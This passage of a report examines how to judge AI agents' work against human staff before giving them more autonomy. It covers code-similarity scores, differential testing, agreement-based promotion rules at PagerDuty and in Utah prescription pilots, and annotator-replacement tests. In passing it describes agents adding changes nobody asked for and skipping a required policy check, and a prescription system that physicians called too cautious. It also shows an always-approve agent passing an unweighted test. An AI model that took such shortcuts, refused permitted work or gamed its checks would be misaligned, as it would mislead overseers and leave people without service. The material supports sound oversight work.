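*Learning to Commit* (2026) also measures file overlap, together with the line deviation ratio, which is the agent's patch length minus the developer's, divided by the developer's. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the developer changed 7 lines and the agent 53, a ratio of about 6.6. A patch with a large ratio may still be correct, but colleagues will have to read and maintain the extra code.

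A syntax-tree comparison breaks each program into a tree of its parts, such as conditions, loops and calculations, and compares the trees, so spacing and layout don't affect the result. CodeBLEU, a widely used score, averages four components: ordinary BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives more weight to programming keywords, the match between syntax trees, and the match in how data moves through the program.

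The structure of a program can stay almost the same while its behaviour changes completely. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) changed one comparison from "not equal" to "equal" in a short function that checks whether a word reads the same backwards. The two versions had a surface similarity of 0.99, averaged over text and syntax tree, and a functional similarity of 0.00. A one-line rewrite that did the same job had a surface similarity to the original of only 0.48.

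Dristi and Dwyer then tested four popular code-similarity scores on 100 pairs of programs that did the same thing and 100 that didn't, repeating this ten times with fresh samples. When the non-equivalent pairs came from unrelated problems, the equivalent pairs scored higher on all four. When they replaced the unrelated programs with slightly altered copies that behaved differently on every test input, the order reversed for all four. The altered copies scored 0.97 on CodeBLEU, while the equivalent programs scored 0.49. On CodeBERTScore, which relies on embeddings, the figures were 0.99 and 0.89. The test was deliberately hard, since the altered copies gave wrong results on every input. But a nearly correct patch with one wrong comparison is a realistic mistake, and one that an agent's reviewers would most want to catch.

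#### Does likeness predict correctness?

Successful patches often look very different from the developer's. Ceka and colleagues studied about 1,500 patches that had passed their tests, written by five agents running on two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A model sorted the patches by how closely they resembled the developer's, and a check by two people on 50 pairs gave a kappa of 0.81. Depending on the agent and model, between 43% and 68% of the successful patches weren't copies or near-copies of the developer's. The share rose with the difficulty of the task, as it did in *XAgent*. A likeness score would therefore penalize agents most on harder tasks, where there are more good ways to solve the problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers'.

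Ceka and colleagues compared only successful patches, so their work shows that a patch can succeed without resembling the developer's, but not whether resemblance makes success more likely. *CONCUR* (2026) includes both correct and incorrect programs. In that study, 23 models each wrote solutions to 115 Java problems in which several parts of a program must run at the same time. An automatic checker looked for errors across the possible orders in which the parts could run, and human reviewers of 115 programs that had passed confirmed that 106 were correct. The correct programs had a higher median CodeBLEU than the incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. phi4:14b and zephyr:7b both had an average CodeBLEU of 0.53, but phi4:14b solved 39 problems at the first attempt and zephyr:7b solved 4.

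However, *PROBE* (2026) found that CodeBLEU scores broadly lined up with correctness when comparing whole models. *CONCUR* shows a similar loose pattern, with the strongest models near the top on both measures. A high average similarity to the reference code can therefore be weak evidence that an agent is competent, but it is little evidence about any single patch. *PROBE* also scores each program against several reference solutions and keeps the best match, which reduces the penalty for a legitimate alternative. But a shadow run normally has only one human submission per case to compare against.

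#### Running both versions

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and records where the results differ. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns up to and including day 30. The developer writes the condition as "days <= 30" and the agent writes "days < 30". The conditions differ by one character, so text measures would score them as nearly identical. If the team runs both versions on last year's return requests, the results differ only for requests made on day 30, which the agent's version refuses.

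When there are no suitable past cases, the team can generate inputs automatically, a technique called differential fuzzing. Dristi and Dwyer ran 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs on each pair of programs and measured functional similarity as the share of identical outputs. They first had a model write the rules for valid inputs and then checked those rules by hand, because differences on impossible inputs are meaningless. The score depends on the mix of inputs. If the generator chose days evenly from 0 to 365, the shop's two versions would match on 99.7% of inputs, but the score would be lower on real data if many customers wait until the last day. A list of the inputs that gave different results is more useful than the percentage.

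Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied the idea to 877 patches that three agents had written for real software projects and that had passed the benchmark's tests. (Flaws in such tests are a separate subject.) Their tool, PatchDiff, works in stages:

1. It runs the project's existing tests to find functions that the patches affect.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
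3. It runs each resulting test 20 times on each version, to weed out tests whose results vary by chance.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%). Wang and colleagues examined 77 of them by hand and classed 22 as incorrect, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain, often because the original request didn't say what should happen in the case the test exposed. Extra changes in the agents' patches explained 27.3% of the differences, and missing changes explained 5.2%.

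When two patches behave differently, someone has to inspect the difference and decide what it means. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of the labels were mistaken and six of the differences were false alarms. Finding no difference doesn't prove that two patches are equivalent, because the tests may have missed an input on which they differ. The agent shouldn't be the only one choosing the inputs, since its tests can share its misunderstanding of the task. In one experiment Wu and colleagues report, two models wrote patches that had to pass automatically generated tests. Of the patches that passed, 22% of one model's and 33% of the other's then failed the benchmark's withheld tests.

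### Sequences of actions

Many jobs at the refund desk are a series of steps. A clerk might open the order, open the delivery record, check the returns policy, issue the refund and send the letter. The agent, working on a copy of the system, might open the delivery record before the order, skip the policy check, issue the same refund and send an equivalent letter.

| How the shop compares them | Agreement |
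|---|---|
| Same step in the same position | 0 of 5 |
| Edit distance, counting steps instead of characters | 60% |
| Steps in common, ignoring order | 80% |
| Final state of the system | Same |

The first row is zero because the agent swapped two steps at the start and then stayed one step ahead of the human. Edit distance gives a higher agreement score, since two edits turn one series into the other. Ignoring the order raises the score further. This suits steps that only look things up, but would be wrong for steps whose order matters, such as checking that the goods have arrived before paying.

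Step matching can also overstate agreement. If the agent took the same five steps as the clerk but typed £490 where the clerk typed £49, comparing only the step names would give 100% agreement. The comparison has to include the inputs to each step, at least for steps that change something. Borovkov and colleagues' replay avoids the shifting problem because the model predicts one step at a time from the real history.

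Final-state comparison checks whether the agent left the system as the clerk did, regardless of the steps it took. The shop connects the agent to a copy of the relevant records as they stood when the case opened, with dummies in place of payment and email. When the agent finishes, the shop compares its changes to the records with the clerk's. It compares only the changes because including the thousands of records that neither touched would push agreement close to 100%. The shop also decides in advance to exclude fields that will always differ, such as timestamps and automatically generated reference numbers. It compares the letters using whichever text comparison it has chosen. Changes that only the agent made deserve special attention because coding agents often add things nobody asked for.

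An agent can reach the same final state as the clerk but take unacceptable steps to get there. In the example, the agent got the right result without checking the policy, and on another case the same shortcut would produce a refund outside the rules. An agent might also open other customers' files, or pay a refund twice and then reverse one payment. The shop can check the agent's log for such problems against a short list of required steps and forbidden actions, separately from the comparison with the clerk.

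Conversations are harder to compare because the customer's replies depend on the questions. To handle this, Atreya and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a past phone call and the details of the transactions, and had it play that customer in a chat with the agent. They then compared the agent's final classification with the bank's record in about 3,000 cases. This is a final-state comparison, since the agent could ask quite different questions from the bank employee as long as the case ended up in the same category. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. A simulated customer has only the original call and the transaction details to draw on, and may be more patient or better organised than a person who has just lost their savings.

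Most jobs need more than one of these comparisons, because a single case can contain a decision, a form, a letter and a series of actions.

| Kind of work | Main comparison | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Table of the clerk's answers against the agent's | Each direction of error |
| Letter from a shared template | Edit distance, then the words that differ | Negations, amounts and dates |
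| Freely written letter | Key facts field by field, and a model judge for the explanation | The judge against staff; tone, by people |
| Form or record | Field by field, with a tolerance for each field | Whole-form matches; fields that are usually blank |
| List | Precision and recall | The cost of each extra or missing item |
| Code | Both versions on the same inputs | Each difference, by a developer; the size of the change |
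| Series of actions | Changes to a copy of the system | Required steps, forbidden actions and changes only the agent made |
| Conversation | Final outcome with a simulated customer | Whether the simulated customers behave like real ones |

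## The case for promoting an agent on its agreement rate

Once the refund desk has rules for when a draft and a human submission count as the same, it can promote the agent when its agreement rate reaches a set pass mark. The case for doing this doesn't depend on clerks always being right. The shop already accepts the mistakes clerks make, so an agent that made the same decisions would leave it no worse off.

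For decisions with one right answer, simple arithmetic supports the argument. The agent can be wrong where the clerk is right only on a request where the two disagree, so:

agent's error rate ≤ clerk's error rate + (1 − A)

The refund agent agreed with the clerks on 94% of requests, so its error rate across the run was at most 6 percentage points above theirs. The shop can know this without checking who was right in any case. But the limit is crude because it treats all mistakes alike. An agent that approved everything would have a lower limit, 5 points, even if all its extra mistakes were overpayments. The limit also applies only to the requests in the run, and it may not hold once the agent's decisions take effect.

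The evidence is cheap to collect because the clerks were going to decide the requests anyway. The shop pays only to run the agent and compare the results. Building a test set with expert answers can cost far more. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling the data, and that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no such test set.

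The cases also come from the shop itself, so they reflect its products, its returns policy and the way its customers explain themselves. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer whose headphones are broken, the customer never gets the letter. The shop can sort the results by type of request. If the agent matches the clerks on 99% of unopened returns but 75% of missing parcels, the shop could let it handle the returns and leave the parcels to the clerks. With only a single overall rate, the shop would have to let it handle both types of request or neither.

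A pass mark also makes the decision harder to fudge. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, advises teams to write down the acceptance or success rate that would justify more autonomy, and the number of cases behind it, before they give an agent more. Once an agent clears the bar, GitLab wants teams to ask at their regular review why its autonomy hasn't widened. Widening autonomy by default seems reasonable for sorting emails, but it is a poor policy where mistakes are expensive or permanent.

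### What live cases reveal

The best evidence for testing on live cases comes from the kidney-scan trial by Kwong and colleagues. Their model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to estimate which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

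The team had 1,643 archived scans and held back a random fifth for testing, on which the model's AUC was 0.90. Between August and December 2020 they ran the model silently on 523 new scans, and its AUC was 0.50. At its working threshold the model predicted surgery for every kidney, which was correct for the 136 that needed it and wrong for the other 387.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the archive and had more blockages on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The archive held processed JPEG images, while the new scans arrived as PNG files. When the team converted the new scans to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where the AUC was 0.91.

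No test on the archive could have found this fault, because the scans held back for testing had the same format as the rest. A similar fault might occur at a refund desk if the clerk saw a customer's photograph at full size and the agent received only a thumbnail. Because the trial was silent, the faulty predictions harmed nobody.

However, the trial is evidence for live running more than for agreement rates. Kwong and colleagues checked the model against whether each child eventually had surgery, not against a clinician's opinion of the same scan. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's preferences, so the two standards overlap. Comparing the model with staff would probably have exposed this fault too, because clinicians don't recommend surgery for every child. That comparison would be less useful for finding a fault that led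 the model and the clinicians to the same wrong answer.

### A promotion rule in full

Weber and Taneja turn the idea into a formal rule for each skill. An agent at first only observes. With a person's permission, it moves to a sandbox tier, where a supervisor reviews every draft. It then moves to a tier where a person approves its outputs before they take effect, and finally it acts alone.

The rule divides the agent's work on one skill into windows, which are blocks of a fixed number of consecutive outputs that don't overlap. For each window, it uses the correction rate:

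correction rate = outputs a person had to correct / outputs in the window

After the observing stage, the agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
3. If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, a set share of the window's outputs reach a set score.
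4. A person has recorded their authorisation.

Demotion, unlike promotion, needs no authorisation. The system lowers the agent's tier automatically if its correction rate rises above a second limit or if incoming cases differ too much from its earlier cases. To go back up, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja base demotion on a rate so that ordinary variation in quality doesn't repeatedly move an agent up and down.

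They fix the gap between compared windows at three but leave the window size, the ceiling and the demotion limit open. Choosing those is a statistical problem in its own right. But the first condition causes trouble whatever the numbers. Suppose the shop uses windows of 100 letters and a ceiling of 5%, and has no quality scorer:

| Corrections in four successive windows | Fewer than three windows earlier? | Within the ceiling? | Ready for authorisation? |
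|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 7, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12, 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No |

The second agent passes although its letters have needed more corrections in each of the last two windows. The last agent has never needed a correction, but it will never pass, because its rate can't fall below zero. Requiring improvement makes sense for an agent that learns from its corrections, as theirs does, but an agent that starts out good shouldn't have to improve. The shop could drop the first condition for any agent that has stayed under the ceiling for several windows in a row.

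The rule also counts corrections a reviewer makes after reading a draft, so it measures something closer to acceptance than to agreement. The shop could adapt it to a shadow run by instead counting mismatches between the draft and the clerk's own letter.

Nobody has shown that the rule works. No skill moved up or down a tier in Weber and Taneja's pilot, which ran 40 to 60 prompts per condition. A language model scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether they gave a realistic next step, before any person had checked them. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved documents and 0.957 once it had material distilled from an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the questions moved to a new topic and returned to 0.957 when the software switched to another way of producing answers. Weber and Taneja both work for Pheo, a vendor, and have an interest in organisations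 adopting such a system.

### Fifty kinds of code change

PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a similar scheme at the company, which makes software that helps engineers respond to outages. Its own engineers use agents to write some of their code. Each change arrives as a pull request, a proposed edit that a colleague reviews before merging it into the main program. The company wants to know which of these edits could skip review.

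The engineers first analysed a few thousand pull requests from the previous six months and sorted them into ten categories by the risk they usually carry. Documentation, configuration changes and third-party software updates are in the lower-risk categories, and new features and database schema changes are in the higher-risk ones. Changes in the same category can differ greatly in impact, so each one also gets an impact tier from one to five. A tier-five change might be a small, mechanical edit to one file, while a tier-one change might affect several services. The ten categories and five tiers make fifty groups.

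For each group, PagerDuty tracks the changeless approval rate:

changeless approval rate = agent pull requests approved without revisions / agent pull requests in the group

A group becomes eligible for automatic approval when it has enough examples and its agreement rate is above its threshold. Teams can apply one threshold to several groups. A person still has to review any change that no written policy covers.

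The system assigns each change to a group twice. Before the agent writes any code, one classifier labels the change based on the ticket and the agent's plan, so that risky work can get extra supervision early. A second classifier reads the finished code and confirms or corrects that label. PagerDuty compares the classifier's labels with people's, which matters because a risky change labeled safe would escape review.

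The company also estimated how much time automatic approval would save for each group. It calculated from the timing of engineers' saved changes that about 97% of pull requests took less than a full workday of active coding, and more than half took less than an hour. Automatic approval would therefore be worthwhile for small jobs that come up every day, provided their group is also safe. The refund desk could make the same calculation. A type of request that comes in twice a year isn't worth automating, and collecting enough matches to judge the agent would take many years.

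In July 2026 PagerDuty was running the classifiers on real work and collecting approval data, but the system wasn't yet making merge decisions. Its engineers were frank about how far the data could be trusted.

An approval without changes doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the work, and neither does a low correction rate. PagerDuty suggests looking at how long and thorough the review was and whether anyone had to repair the code later, but considers none of these a perfect measure. Early users are also unrepresentative because they tend to believe in the system, tolerate its mistakes and interpret unclear results in its favour. When agents' pull requests do better than people's, the engineers can't tell whether the code has fewer errors or is just easier to review.

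A silent shadow run avoids some of these problems. A clerk who hasn't seen the agent's draft can't approve it without checking, and if the agent gets a copy of every request, enthusiasts can't choose which ones it handles. This gives supporters of promotion by agreement rate a good reason to rely on hidden drafts wherever possible, even though approvals are easier to collect.

### Losing the evidence after promotion

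PagerDuty also describes a problem that hiding the drafts doesn't solve. Once a group of changes merges automatically, people stop reviewing those changes, and the approval data stop coming in. The same thing would happen at the refund desk. If clerks no longer handle unopened returns, there are no human submissions to compare with the agent's decisions, and the agreement rate that justified the promotion stays at its last value. If the agent's supplier then updated the underlying model, or the shop changed its returns policy, the old rate wouldn't reflect the change.

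Weber and Taneja's demotion rule has the same weakness. When an agent acts alone, people step in only for exceptions. If the system counts every output that nobody looked at as uncorrected, the correction rate will fall towards zero once checking stops, and a rule based on it will never trigger a demotion. The check for unfamiliar cases and a quality scorer would still work, but they rely on software rather than people to judge the agent's output.

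To make up for the lost data, PagerDuty plans to have its engineers look at reversed changes, follow-up repairs, failed releases and incidents after a promotion. They would also send a sample of automatically merged changes for human review, and occasionally return a whole group to full review to check whether its results are still good.

Signals of failure work better for software than for refunds. Broken code often causes a visible fault that someone traces to a particular change. Customers rarely complain about overpayments, so a shop that relied on complaints would mostly see wrongful refusals. For refunds, the shop has to rely more on the sample, which it can improve by hiding the agent's drafts. For example, it could send a random one in twenty returns to a clerk, who decides without seeing the draft, and act on the clerk's decision. This would be a small, permanent shadow run, and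 it would use a little of the time the promotion saved.

Two of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* already sample in a similar way. They have a language model score its confidence in each of the agent's responses. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random share of the high-confidence ones. The random share matters because without it nobody would find out when the model was confident but wrong.

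Weber and Taneja want the system to withdraw autonomy immediately, while PagerDuty leaves the decision to engineering leaders. Those leaders may also want to reduce autonomy for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance, such as an approaching product launch. An automatic rule is safer when mistakes pile up quickly, as they would if an agent wrongly paid hundreds of refunds overnight. The two approaches can be combined, with software suspending an agent and a person deciding whether to reinstate it. PagerDuty keeps an agent's permissions in a separate written policy, so its leaders can narrow or remove them without altering the agent.

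### How teams evaluate agents in practice

Few organisations seem to work the way either scheme describes. *Measuring Agents in Production* collected its data between April and November 2025, through 20 interviews and a survey that included 86 systems already in use or in a pilot. Only 39% of teams compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. A clean comparison was difficult for one interviewed team because its agent had replaced both staff and older software.

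Of the 31 teams that answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Many teams combined methods. Teams whose staff check the output gather approvals and corrections, not the independent human work that a shadow run supplies. Their agents also had little autonomy, with 68% taking no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

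These figures are a year old, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own professional contacts, mostly in the Americas. They present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as precise estimates for the whole industry. Still, some teams gave a reason that is likely to last, which is that most agents' work has no check as quick as compiling code or running tests. Mistakes by an agent that handles insurance matters may show up much later, as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

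*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) makes a related point about smaller companies. It cites research in which firms had built advanced agents but didn't use them because they couldn't verify the output, and in many settings trusted only human review. The paper recommends letting agents handle standard cases alone only after measurements are stable and proper governance is in place. It is conceptual and has no field data, so it can't show how stable the measurements need to be.

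### Prescription renewals in Utah

The clearest public example of promotion by agreement rate comes from medicine. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend the enforcement of certain state rules while a company tests an AI service. One such company is Legion Health, whose system renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the stages:

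| Stage | When a physician checks | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterwards | Over 99% |
| Later requests | Monthly, on a random sample | No figure given |

Physicians may disagree with the system on at most 4 of the first 250 requests and 9 of the next 1,000. The second, stricter test comes once the system is already sending prescriptions to pharmacies, so its failures would reach patients. But the checking continues, so evidence keeps coming in after the first promotion. Under the agreement the system can't start new treatments or change doses, and it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects, for example, suicidal thoughts or pregnancy.

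Results are available from an earlier Utah pilot by another company, Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go out. Doctronic must also report each month how often physicians agree with the system, with separate figures for the requests it accepts and those it denies.

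To support its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 online urgent-care appointments, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, although its leading diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It held back the other 28%, and physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions, calling the rest too cautious. Overall, physicians agreed with the system in about 85% of cases, below the 99.2% for treatment plans in the urgent-care study. The two studies measured different work in different ways, which is a good reason to base an agent's promotion on how it performs in the specific job it will do.

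Doctronic also reported a figure of 97%. When the first physician asked for more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. This method can only raise the rate, because nobody gave a second review to the renewals that the first physician had approved, some of which might also have drawn an objection. Both 91% and 97% are below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion. Both are also approval rates from an interested party, since the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own and judged the system's recommendations directly. The state has since begun an independent review.

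Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals after seeing the cases where physicians thought it was too cautious. That would probably raise the agreement rate, but the system could also approve some renewals it had been right to hold back. The company would need new results to find out, since the existing ones come from the old version.

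The system has not yet earned promotion. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the project only after launch. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The pilot had not left that first phase after seven months, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, still described a physician approving each recommendation. In the next phase, physicians would check cases afterward. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a review of the next 1,000, while Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample, which would be a much lighter check.

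The agreement rate has not been the only influence on what the system may do. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state continued the pilot after the board's protest but removed two drugs from the list. This demoted the system for two kinds of work, though HealthDay doesn't link the change to any measured rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic graded each disagreement by medical risk and ranked none above "minor-to-moderate".

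In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots that follow a similar pattern. Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay, physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, review those for the next 400 patients weekly after they go out, and then check at least 10% once a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, which answers one objection to Doctronic's arrangement. The other two companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight, much as Weber and Taneja require a recorded authorisation in addition to the numbers.

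## The case for comparing the agent with how well people agree

The refund agent matched the clerks on 94% of requests, so it would fail a 95% pass mark. But the shop can't tell whether 95% is a sensible pass mark without knowing how often two clerks would match if each decided the same requests separately. If they would agree on 99%, an agent at 94% is making some decisions that a competent clerk would not make. If they would agree on 90%, the agent is closer to the clerks than they are to one another, and the shop would be denying the agent a permission it gives every new clerk. On this view, the shop should first measure how often clerks agree with one another, then ask whether the agent could replace one of them without anyone noticing from the decisions.

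Human-human agreement also limits how well an agent can score. Two clerks who are each right on 95% of requests, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on about 90%. An agent that was always right would match either of them on only 95%. The same arithmetic applies to Utah's requirement of over 98% agreement for Legion Health. If two equally accurate physicians working separately would agree on 95% of renewals, a faultless system would match each of them on about 97% and fail. (Utah's physicians review the system's own recommendations, which probably pushes agreement up.)

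### Essay marking

The idea has a long history in software that marks essays. An essay has no correct score to look up, so developers build the software from essays that people have already marked and judge it by how closely its marks match theirs. In high-stakes tests, two people often mark the same essay, so developers also know how closely the markers agree with each other. Foltz (2012) describes comparing these two kinds of agreement as the field's most common benchmark.

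Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, turned the benchmark into guidelines. Testing researchers usually cite three cut-offs from their work:

1. The quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
2. That kappa should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers.
3. The standardised difference between the average machine score and the average human score should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

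The second rule compares the machine's agreement with the markers to the markers' agreement with each other. If two markers reach a kappa of 0.82, a machine at 0.74 passes and a machine at 0.71 doesn't. The first rule sets a minimum for the machine's agreement. If the markers reach only 0.65, a machine that reaches 0.68 with them fails, even though it agrees with them more than they do with each other. That seems right, because markers who agree so little are a poor standard, and the testing company should improve the marking before automating it.

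For the third rule, the standardised difference is:

d = (average machine score − average human score) / s

Here s is the typical spread of the scores, the square root of the average of the two variances. The rule detects a machine that is consistently a little too generous, an error that quadratic weights barely penalise. Suppose the clerks refund 56% of the price on average, the agent refunds 64%, and s is 40 percentage points. Then d is 0.20 and the agent fails, however high its kappa.

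Agreement was never meant to be sufficient. Williamson's framework treats it as one of five kinds of evidence, along with whether the software suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether it holds up across different tasks and test forms, and how it affects the people tested, including particular groups of them. Agreement measures are still used, though. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on machine scoring in state tests, includes exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its metrics.

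### Why the test needs a margin

The essay rules compare measured figures with fixed cut-offs without allowing for chance, so a poor agent can come within 0.10 of the human figure by luck on a small sample. An ordinary significance test doesn't help, because it is designed to detect a difference, and a small sample usually has too little data to show one. A shop that took "no significant difference" as a pass would make promotion easier by collecting less data.

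In a non-inferiority test, the shop starts by assuming that the agent is worse than a person by at least some margin, fixed in advance, and promotes the agent only if the data rule that out. Suppose the margin is 5 points, a second clerk matches the first on 90% of requests, and the agent matches the first on 88%. Suppose also that on 12% of requests, either the agent or the second clerk matches the first clerk, but not both. With 50 requests, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 10 points, so the agent fails. With 1,000 requests and the same percentages, the gap is unlikely to exceed 4 points, so the agent passes.

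### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built such a test for language models that label data in place of people. It needs at least three people who have all labelled the same sample. For a refund desk with three clerks, Amir, Beth and Carl, it works like this:

1. Leave one clerk out, say Carl.
2. For each request, find the share of the remaining clerks whose decision matches the agent's, and the share whose decision matches Carl's.
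3. Give the agent a point if its share is at least as high as Carl's, and give Carl a point if his is at least as high as the agent's. In a tie both get one.
4. Average the points over all requests. Call the agent's average f and Carl's average h.
5. Use a paired t-test, which works from the difference on each request, to check whether f is greater than h − ε, where ε is the margin. If the result is significant, the agent wins against Carl.
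6. Repeat with Amir and then Beth left out, using a stricter significance threshold to allow for running several tests at once.

The agent's winning rate is the share of clerks it wins against. Calderon and his co-authors consider the replacement justified if this rate is at least 0.5, though they suggest a stricter threshold where the stakes are high.

Suppose the three clerks each decide the same 100 requests without seeing one another's answers. All three agree on 85. Amir is alone in his decision on 4, Beth on 3 and Carl on 8, so any two clerks agree on 90% of requests on average. The agent matches Amir on 92, Beth on 93 and Carl on 88, an average of 91%. On a plain comparison of averages, it already fits in as well as the clerks do. The test gives this:

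| Clerk left out | Agent closer to the other two | Clerk closer to the other two | Tie | f | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 3 | 3 | 94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Beth | 2 | 3 | 95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Carl | 7 | 3 | 90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With a margin of 0.15, the agent wins against all three clerks, so its winning rate is 1. But this agent approved all 100 requests, including 3 that all the clerks refused. Nearly all its points come from ties on requests that nobody would refuse, and most of the rest come from comparisons with Carl, who refuses more often than the other clerks.

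Calderon and colleagues warn about this. In one set of ratings they used, 89% of the scores were 5 out of 5, and a model that always answered 5 would have passed. To correct for this, they weight each case by the inverse of how common its label is among the remaining people, so that the refusals together count as much as the approvals together. At the refund desk, Amir and Beth both refused four requests, Carl refused three of those four, and the agent refused none of them. With the weights and a margin of 0.15, the agent doesn't win against any clerk, however the shop classes the requests on which the two remaining clerks split. A desk where refusals are rare should use the weighted version by default.

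A shop should choose the margin as carefully as the weights. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for casual online workers, reasoning that expert time costs more, so a buyer should accept a larger loss to save it. A model can therefore "win" against an expert while doing worse: with f at 0.80, h at 0.93 and enough cases, it passes. That may be a fair trade for a researcher who needs ten thousand labels, but it is a bad one for an agent that pays out money on its own, where an error costs more than the clerk's time was worth. Calderon and colleagues list the cost of mistakes among the things that can justify a margin. A shop should make that the main consideration and set a tighter margin for each higher tier.

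The verdict can depend heavily on the margin. In a test of four models, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when the margin was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. At the refund desk, even without the weights, cutting the margin from 0.10 to 0.05 would reduce the agent's winning rate from 1 to one third. A shop that picks its margin after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict it wants.

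Calderon and colleagues tried six models, now old, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. Models that passed usually needed fewer than 100 cases with a margin of 0.2, and between 100 and 150 with a margin of 0.1. On three datasets, the best model failed however many cases they used.

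### Swapping one label in a panel

The three-clerk example assumes that Amir, Beth and Carl all decided the same 100 requests. Real shifts rarely allow that. Omar and colleagues, a team that includes all three authors of the earlier test, designed AltRA-Test for samples in which different people handled different cases. It still needs at least three separate human answers per case, but it doesn't matter whose they are. The calculation goes as follows:

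1. Draw a random sample of cases from the set, as many as the set contains, allowing the same case to come up more than once.
2. For each case, draw three of its human labels. This is the all-human panel.
3. Make a copy of the panel in which the agent's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels.
5. Subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
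6. Repeat several hundred times. The agent passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here k is the number of labels in each panel, and c is the largest proportional rise in disagreement that the shop will accept. Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1. The factor 3/k shrinks the margin for larger panels, where one replaced label matters less. With panels of three, the agent may lower the clerks' alpha by at most 0.01 if it is 0.90, and by at most 0.06 if it is 0.40. The margin is therefore stricter for work on which clerks agree more, and the shop can set it without deciding what a clerk's time is worth.

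For the 100 requests above, the clerks' alpha is 0.39 and the margin is about 0.06. When the agent that approves everything replaces one label per request, alpha falls to about 0.18, a drop of more than three times the margin. The agent fails without any special weighting because alpha corrects for chance agreement. An agent that always sided with the majority of the three clerks would raise alpha to about 0.55.

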